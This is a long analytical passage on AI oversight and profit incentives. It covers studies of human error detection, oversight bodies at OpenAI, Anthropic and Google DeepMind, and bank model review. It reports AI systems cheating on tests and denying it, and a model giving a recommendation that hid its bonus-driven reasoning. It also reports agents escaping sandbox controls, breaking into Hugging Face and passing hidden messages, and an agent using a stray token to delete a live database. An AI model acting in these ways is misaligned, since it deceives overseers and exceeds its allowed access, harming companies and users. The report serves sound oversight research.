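Poor records weaken the case for separation, because in the model by Landier and colleagues an independent risk manager adds less as the evidence gets worse. They also weaken the case for oversight by the owner, since she can't learn from losses that never reach her. The case for outside oversight gains the most, because outsiders can combine reports from many firms. If 100 lenders of this size used the same system and reported its failures to one body, that body would have the 30,000 decisions within a week.

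### One reviewer and thousands of actions

A bank's risk staff may spend days on a large loan, but AI overseers often get far less time per decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

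Agents make the problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that agents handle 100 loan applications a day for the lending firm and take 30 actions on each, such as reading a payslip or emailing the applicant. A full-time overseer who spends six hours a day on reviews has about seven seconds for each of the 3,000 actions. If a proper check takes a minute, she can check 360 actions, or 12%. The head of the firm, who can spare half an hour a day, can check 1%.

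Now suppose that each of them notices 40% of the faulty actions she checks:

| Reviewer | Chance of catching a fault that occurs once | Chance of catching a fault that occurs 20 times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time overseer | 5% | 63% |
| Head of the firm | 0.4% | 8% |

Volume is therefore a reason to separate the overseer from the person who profits, at least where a firm can afford a full-time overseer. An outsider who visits once a year can't intervene in time, though she can examine the firm's records and limits.

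Firms have so far coped partly by limiting how many steps agents take without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. About three-quarters relied mainly on people to judge the results. The amount of review needed also depends on the system. The paper cites another study in which two systems had nearly the same accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

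As AI agents take on more work, overseers will have to rely less on checking individual actions and more on setting limits in advance. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, calls this "steering", which includes deciding what an agent may do without permission. Steering takes much less time than reviewing every action, but it involves setting rules, where a profit motive is hardest to see.

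How much checking is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss from errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that escapes loses 10 hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. But if the person who decides how much to check bears only a fifth of the loss, checking is worthwhile for her only above 22.5%. An owner in that position who thought only about money would stop checking a system that was wrong 10% of the time, even though checking would save more time than it took when everyone affected is counted.

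Other AI models could do some of the checking, since they don't get tired, but they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made them worth only about two independent votes.

### Do people notice AI errors?

Separating oversight from profit removes a reason to ignore faults, but this helps only if the overseer notices them. In recent experiments, people with no stake in an AI system missed many of its errors.

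In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent.

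They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time was probably spent on repairs.

Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a task where the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

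A much larger experiment found that detection depends heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules on what to count. A lender's overseer might similarly spot a mistyped income but miss a system that treats seasonal work as unemployment.

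Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, an owner who has built her business on an AI system probably thinks well of AI, which is a reason, apart from her financial interest, to have someone else oversee it.

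Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of showing people what an agent had done. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate in their judgements, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error.

People miss errors in each other's work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine, and short training courses improved this only modestly.

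Independence alone achieves little if the overseer misses most faults. Suppose an independent overseer acts on 95% of the faults she notices and an owner acts on 70% (both figures are invented). If both notice 39% of faults, as the programmers did, the independent overseer stops 37% of them and the owner stops 27%. But an owner skilled enough to notice 57% would stop 40%, more than that independent overseer. Independence becomes more valuable as skill improves. If both noticed 80%, the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 20.

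These results support putting the most capable person in charge. That may be the owner for mistakes about local borrowers and an outside specialist for flaws in the model. However, the experiments only roughly resemble real oversight. A permanent overseer could learn how a system usually behaves, which would help her. But real systems may fail less often than the coding agent did, so her attention would drift more easily.

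### Skills that fade

Even a skilled overseer may lose that skill over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent through practice, and that the AI system now does the work that gave them that practice. It gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system, and raises the question of when she would lose her ability to notice what is missing.

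The article is an opinion piece and offers little direct evidence of lost skill. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, despite having the information to catch the problem. Those studies show that people rely too heavily on automation, which can happen without any loss of skill. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues "my coding skills are getting rusty", but this is anecdotal.

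If skills fade, the case for the owner weakens most, because it depends on what she learned from 20 years of lending in the same town. After five years of the system making every decision, she would still remember how the cannery's workers repay but would know little about a warehouse that had opened since. A bank can recruit risk managers who have recently worked as traders, but if AI systems do all the lending, nobody will have recent experience of it. Outside verifiers examine many systems, so they at least practise finding faults, but they may never have made a loan.

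The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. The head of the lending firm could decide 20 randomly chosen applications a week, 4% of the firm's total, before seeing the system's answers. Comparing her decisions with the system's would also show her where they disagree.

She could also find out how well she oversees the system. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues want to judge oversight by measures such as how often people detect and override wrong outputs. Their report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, also discusses studies that would compare different designs. A firm could run a simple test by having someone plant errors in the files she reviews and count how many she finds.

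### When the system supplies the evidence

Leeson's managers at Barings relied on records that he had falsified. An AI overseer may face a similar problem even if every colleague is honest, because the system produces much of the evidence about what it did.

AI systems don't always report their conduct accurately. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in British government tests, and most would not admit it when asked. Firms often use a second AI model to watch an agent's actions and read its written reasoning, but this may become less effective. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected,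 according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

An overseer who hopes for good news is more easily misled by a report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lending system has a serious fault. If it has none, its report is always clean. If it has one, its report is still clean half the time. A neutral overseer who reads a clean report should conclude that the chance of a fault is about 11%. An owner who wants to believe the report might assume that a faulty system would produce a clean one only one time in 20, and so put the chance at about 1%. If an investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5%, only the neutral overseer will investigate.

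The AI system may also give advice that favours the person it reports to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models to advise a fictional company on whether to fund projects such as a research programme. The models could see that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials, the company was on course to clear the target narrowly. In the rest, it would miss the target by $30,000 unless it cut spending. The instructions always told the model to be objective, but said it reported to either the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

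When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the project's budget, compared with 3.5 points more for models that reported to the board and 4.3 for those that reported to the auditor. Some of this may be a reasonable response to a shortfall in income. But in a follow-up with four of the models, the effect fell from 12.2 points to 4.2 when the bonus belonged to another executive instead of the model's supervisor. The models also showed no such effect when a cut would not have changed operating income.

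The result is tentative. Reporting to the chief executive did not differ significantly from reporting to the auditor at the usual 5% level, though it did differ significantly from the other two combined. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect, and newer models may behave differently.

In one trial, the model wrote in its reasoning that the cut would earn the chief executive his bonus, but that the bonus should not drive the decision. It sent him a recommendation in favour of the cut that mentioned only business reasons. If the head of the lending firm asked an AI assistant to summarise the tests of her own system, the summary might be biased in her favour, and she would have her own reasons to believe it.

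This difference from banking strengthens the case for separating oversight from profit and for outside oversight. A firm can have its AI monitors report to the board or an auditor, but even an independent overseer can be misled if she reads only the system's own account. She also needs records that the system can't write or change, such as bank transfers and complaints from applicants.

### The missing experiment

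No published experiment appears to have varied an overseer's stake in an AI system's earnings and then counted the faults they caught. More broadly, research on human oversight provides little evidence about real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of it is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the closest parallel, an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the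 explanations were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

Participants with those bonuses resembled an owner who keeps her loans and wants them repaid. They wanted to know about risks to their own money but preferred not to learn that the system was unfair to others. Such motivated inattention could damage an owner's oversight. However, Chan's participants were deciding on loans, and nobody had asked them to find faults in the system or decide whether to stop it.

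Other studies have varied pay, but they rewarded accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, which made no meaningful difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not improve overall accuracy, though it seemed to help with harder cases. These results suggest that bonuses don't easily improve detection, but they don't show what happens when an overseer earns more by letting a fault pass.

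An experiment to fill the gap could work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit experienced loan officers and give each of them an AI lending system to oversee, using past applications with known outcomes.
2. They plant faults in some of the systems. Some faults approve people who can't repay, and others refuse people who would have repaid. The remaining systems have no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms.
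3. They assign each officer at random to one of the four pay schemes in the table below.
4. They record which files and test results each officer chooses to open.
5. They pay every officer a small bonus for a correct private guess about whether the system is faulty.
6. Each officer then decides whether to halt the system.

| Pay scheme | Whom it resembles |
|---|---|
| Fixed fee | A salaried, independent overseer |
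| Fee for every loan the system makes | An owner who sells her loans on |
| Share of the gains and losses on the loans | An owner who keeps her loans |
| Fixed fee, plus a bonus if a re-check confirms the officer's report | An outside auditor under the new system in Gujarat |

The last three steps would show whether an officer failed to look, looked but didn't notice, or noticed and let the system run. Each failure needs a different remedy. Separation should help most with the third, and training with the second.

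The two kinds of planted fault would test whether the owner is the best overseer. If she is, officers who share in gains and losses should catch the most faults of both kinds. Chan's results suggest that they would do well on bad loans and worse on wrongful refusals, which would support leaving credit risk to the owner and fairness to someone else. If all four groups missed about the same number of faults, firms should spend less effort on independence and more on skill, time and better evidence.

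If one pay scheme reduced the share of faults that officers caught from 40% to 30%, the experiment would need about 350 faulty systems in each group, each reviewed by a different officer, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even an experiment that large could not reproduce the position of an owner who has spent two years and her savings on a system, because the officers would be working for a few hours and modest sums. A bank with hundreds of branches could come closer by choosing at random which branch managers earn a bonus on AI lending, and having someone else re-check a sample of the managers' decisions a year later.

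## Oversight roles at large firms

Until someone runs such an experiment, outsiders can judge the overseers at large AI companies only by how much freedom their positions give them and by what happened when safety cost money. Events in 2026 provided some evidence on both. OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computer systems, Anthropic's took unplanned actions on real websites, and both companies halted or delayed valuable work.

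### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. The charity's board has a Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members and could halt the release of any system it found unsafe, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health.

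The committee owes much of its formal protection to state officials. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return for Delaware's consent:

- The committee stays with the charity. It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
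- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The charity appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The first promise matters most because it stops a company from setting itself lenient thresholds and using them to overrule the committee. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, counted 20 concessions in all in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

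The separation is weaker than these promises suggest. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, seven of the charity's eight directors at the time of the restructuring also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter was the exception. The committee therefore belongs to a board on which nearly every member also helps direct the business.

The charity also profits from the models. It received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The directors don't receive this money personally, but a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the charity $1.3 billion. They are supposed to ignore the charity's financial interest when they decide on safety. The agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues also tried to be impartial, but still strongly favored their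 own side.

In September 2026 the charity added Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, to the committee. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make this risk acceptable. A company that wanted a compliant overseer would be unlikely to choose someone with these views.

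His appointment also shows how few people are qualified for this work. Christiano was already advising the government's AI testing centre when he joined OpenAI's committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will now recuse himself at the centre from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge this way. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026), Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents by the time Christiano joined.

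### OpenAI's reviews and its stop switch

A committee of part-time directors can't follow every model, so most of the daily work falls to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The group's members know the models well, but they advise the people who run the business and can't overrule them.

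OpenAI described its current reviews on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that each model goes through three stages:

1. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet, because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well.
2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for ordinary work. It can now reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
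3. In external deployment, customers use it.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says the risk changes greatly at the second stage, so it tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. This is better than a single review before release, because a model can do serious damage inside the company before any customer sees it.

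OpenAI tightened these rules after a July 2026 incident that it called a "warning shot". During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they left each other messages in a service that stored software packages.

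OpenAI has built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into their program. If the Control Room fails, frontier research models stop.

An incident on 20 September shows why a fast switch is not enough. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. At one action every five seconds, an agent would take seven actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

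A large group of agents can do a lot in the 35 seconds before the switch takes effect. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and at the same pace, that many would take 70,000 actions in that time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and recommends structured documentation of the evidence for safety before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally this would amount to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now. A firm rule would make researchers argue for continuing, as an automatic halt would at the lender, but it would still matter who decides whether the argument is convincing.

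### Anthropic's officer and its trustees

Anthropic divides oversight between an insider who can act quickly and outsiders who have no stake in the company. The insider is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy that matches safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. The officer also handles reports from staff that the company has broken the policy, and must tell the board about serious breaches.

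In 2024 Anthropic gave this post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is also its chief science officer. Supporters of owner oversight would consider him close to ideal because he understands the models, has the authority to hold one back, and owns part of a company that a disaster could ruin. But he also helps decide what the company builds, so he would probably fail the test that the CJEU applies to data protection officers. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but not their attachment to years of their own work.

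Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is made up of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, as a member. The Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive.

This gives the trustees a great deal of power over several years but very little over an imminent release. Anthropic has tried to involve them earlier. According to Anthropic (2026), a change in April 2026 entitled the Trust to regular briefings and allowed it to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the company's choice of reviewers, so management can no longer choose a lenient one on its own.

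The trustees have a more direct say when Anthropic wants to justify a model by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already create. Both the board and the Trust must then approve, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Marginal risk is a tempting argument because every company can use it at once. If five companies each add an independent 2% chance of a disaster, and each calls that small, the combined chance is almost 10%. Someone without shares in any of them is better placed to object.

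Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of its shareholders could change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. This protects investors if the trustees behave absurdly, but it also allows such a majority to end the trustees' independence.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies almost entirely on insiders for oversight. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory must draw up a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous ability. Internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the plan. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the first council, and the laboratory's chief operating officer helped lead the second.

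These people have the knowledge and rank that a good overseer needs, but they work for the company that sells the models and sets their pay. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above them, and two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Unlike at OpenAI and Anthropic, no outside trust or charity has a veto.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. DeepMind may be safer in one respect, since Google earns most of its money from other products and could survive cancelling a model more easily than a company that sells little else. But if Google's leaders rejected a warning from DeepMind's overseers, the overseers could take it only to a regulator or the press.

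Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety summary for the model. The company said the release was experimental.

### What the companies gave up

Oversight structures have little effect unless companies use them, and in 2026 the companies sometimes gave up time and money to do so. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks. It also paused its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The halt lasted 11 days, almost a fifth of the usual two months between releases.

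OpenAI also withheld a model it had already paid to build. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Anthropic's delay is in some ways more impressive, because no incident forced it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

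The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small largely because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, as does work at its rivals. The forecast is a reason to doubt that one company's pause makes the world much safer, but not that the company made a real sacrifice. Six weeks may also still be enough to fix a particular security fault.

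These decisions seem to have come from the companies' leaders, so they are only weak evidence about independent overseers. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and CBS News describes the decision on Astra as OpenAI's own, so it is unclear whether the safety committee had to insist. A harder test would be a case where the chief executive wanted to release a model and the overseer did not. No such case has become public at any of the three companies. This may be because executives anticipate the overseer's answer, as the trader does in the model by Landier and colleagues, or because the overseers give way.

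### Warnings, dismissals and late reports

Less senior staff have had a less reassuring experience. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. One resignation doesn't show which of them is right, but Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the company turned test results into public assurances.

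OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed that autumn also disagree about the reason. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three supporters of whistleblowers, reports that the researchers lost their jobs two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord. One had been a contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. A third said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

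OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, and the commentary was written by people who campaign on behalf of people in this position. A company does need to protect secrets, since a leaked security flaw could help an attacker. But evaluators inside these companies depend on colleagues who are supposed to help outside evaluators, and whatever OpenAI's reasons were, those colleagues now have to guess how much help could get them fired.

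*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed the most serious risks, but OpenAI says the team remains. Any change in who leads such a team would affect a board committee that relies on it for evidence, even if the committee's own powers stayed the same.

Both companies have also been slow to find or report incidents. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI now lets any employee propose an incident for publication without going through their manager. If people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, decides.

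In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, longer than in any of its other known cases, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". In an October report on this and similar incidents, Anthropic described the impact as minimal and said it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

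The profit motive explains little of this delay. The company gained nothing from the false tip, and once it knew about the wider problem, it accepted a restriction on its own research. Its overseers didn't know what the model had done. Without that information, even a fully independent officer with the power to stop the model would have done no better in those two months.

### Duties inside the firm

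Companies can still change most of these arrangements themselves. The White House accord adds some common promises for the six that signed it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies agreed with the government in December:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor model safety |
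| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, as an aim |

Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check. If a company doesn't yet have an independent board committee, management will pick the auditor before the committee first meets. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The promises also don't specify whom the internal team reports to, so a company could keep its promise with a team that answers to the head of product.

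State laws are binding but leave even more of the structure to the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models above a certain size. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it widely inside the firm, and which internal governance practices ensure this happens. The law doesn't prescribe those practices or require an independent overseer.

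OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a company can meet this duty without naming an individual. Its chapter on responsibility for managing risk names only two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited. A British bank would have to tell its regulator which person was responsible. OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the framework, and the company presents important changes to the safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's consent.

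In California, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money. The publicity would probably worry the company's executives more. A company can also change an inconvenient framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 does more for the people who work under an overseer. It bars companies from punishing staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the firm. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board even if a manager doesn't want it to. The law doesn't protect reports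 to outside evaluators, so it would offer limited help to an employee fired for talking to one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Both states set a high threshold for such incidents, which the false police tip would probably not have met. The deadlines also help only after a company has noticed an incident, and noticing was what took Anthropic so long.

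### How banks challenge their own models

Most large firms only use AI models, and of these firms, banks have the most experience checking them. A bank may rely on hundreds of models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and the people who build or use a model have an interest in its approval. American regulators therefore developed the idea of "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people critically examine a model and are able to get it changed.

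The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator made the term standard in guidance they issued in 2011. The guidance sets three conditions for an effective challenge. The reviewers need the right incentives, so they should be separate from the model's developers, and the bank shouldn't pay them for approving it. They also need enough technical skill to find the model's flaws and enough influence to make others act on what they find. These conditions closely match the fitting intentions, epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an AI overseer.

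For an AI system that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the review has three parts:

1. The reviewers examine the design. They ask what data the developers used, what they assumed, and whether the system would still work for borrowers unlike those in the data.
2. They monitor it in use, for example by checking whether the applicants have changed or whether loan officers override it more often.
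3. They compare its predictions with what happened.

For the third part, suppose the system predicts that 5% of 1,000 new borrowers will default. If borrowers default independently of each other, the bank should expect about 50 defaults, and the number should fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. If 70 default, chance is an unlikely explanation. The head of lending might blame a local factory closure, and she might be right, since such events make borrowers default together. But she has to convince someone who gains nothing from keeping the system and chose the range before the results came in.

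The bank can refuse to use a model that fails, restrict it to certain loans, or require a safety margin until the developers fix it. It should apply the same scrutiny to models it buys, though the seller may withhold details of how it built them. Internal auditors check whether the reviewers have done their job.

Effective challenge can still fail under pressure. In January 2012, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new risk model for a trading unit that had exceeded its limits. The model roughly halved the unit's reported risk, partly because of a spreadsheet error, and the unit later lost about $6 billion. The bank's 2013 inquiry found that the unit had pressed for quick approval, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's flaws. Although the reviewers had not built the model and did not trade on it, they lacked the standing to make the unit wait.

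In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that keeps the idea of effective challenge but leaves more to each bank's judgement. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it applies to a conventional system that scores a loan application but not to an agent that reads payslips and emails questions to the applicant. Banks can still apply the same principles to agents, but reviewers will find it harder because nobody can compare an agent's thousands of small actions with a single predicted default rate.

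### Who can say no

The arrangements differ most in who depends on whom:

| Overseer | Who appoints them | Who pays them | Who can remove them | Can they stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The charity's board | Not given in OpenAI's account of its structure | The charity's board | Yes, they can halt a release |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company | The company | The company | No, they recommend |
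| Anthropic's scaling officer | The company | The company | The company | Yes, jointly with the chief executive under the 2025 policy |
| Anthropic's Trust | The existing trustees | They hold no stake in the company | The trustees, by not re-electing them | Only releases justified by marginal risk; otherwise through the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | The company | The company | The company | Yes, by refusing a response plan, unless Google's leaders overrule them |
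| A bank's model reviewers | The bank's risk department | The bank, but not for approvals | The bank | Usually before use, unless executives grant an exception |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, and Anthropic's trustees are the least dependent on the people they oversee. A developer could combine these strengths. Trustees without shares would appoint a small safety committee that could halt training as well as releases. An irrevocable fund, like the one that pays Meta's Oversight Board, would pay the committee. Its members would need their own technical staff, because even independent directors may know very little if they see only what the company's safety team shows them.

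Even that committee would meet too rarely to stop an agent that reaches the internet overnight. An automatic halt like OpenAI's can stop it, and the committee can then decide whether a costly run may restart. A company would lose some time to false alarms, but it could lose less by letting a duty officer restart minor jobs and reserving the committee for the most capable models.

A large lender needs less than this, since its mistakes rarely threaten anyone beyond its customers and creditors. It could have its AI reviewers report to the chief risk officer, keep lending volumes out of their bonuses, and let them reject or suspend a system. The head of lending could still request an exception, but only in writing to the board's risk committee, with the reviewers present. Credit Suisse's exception for Archegos did not have to go through this kind of process.

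## Oversight at small firms

A small firm has no risk committee to approve exceptions, and often has nobody whose main job is to check the AI system. The owner usually chooses the system, sets its permissions and deals with the damage when it fails. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had such a failure in April 2026.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of its systems. When its login details didn't work, the agent searched for others and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume containing PocketOS's live database at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane,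 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The backups were in the same volume and were lost with it, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday from separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had spoken to Crane.

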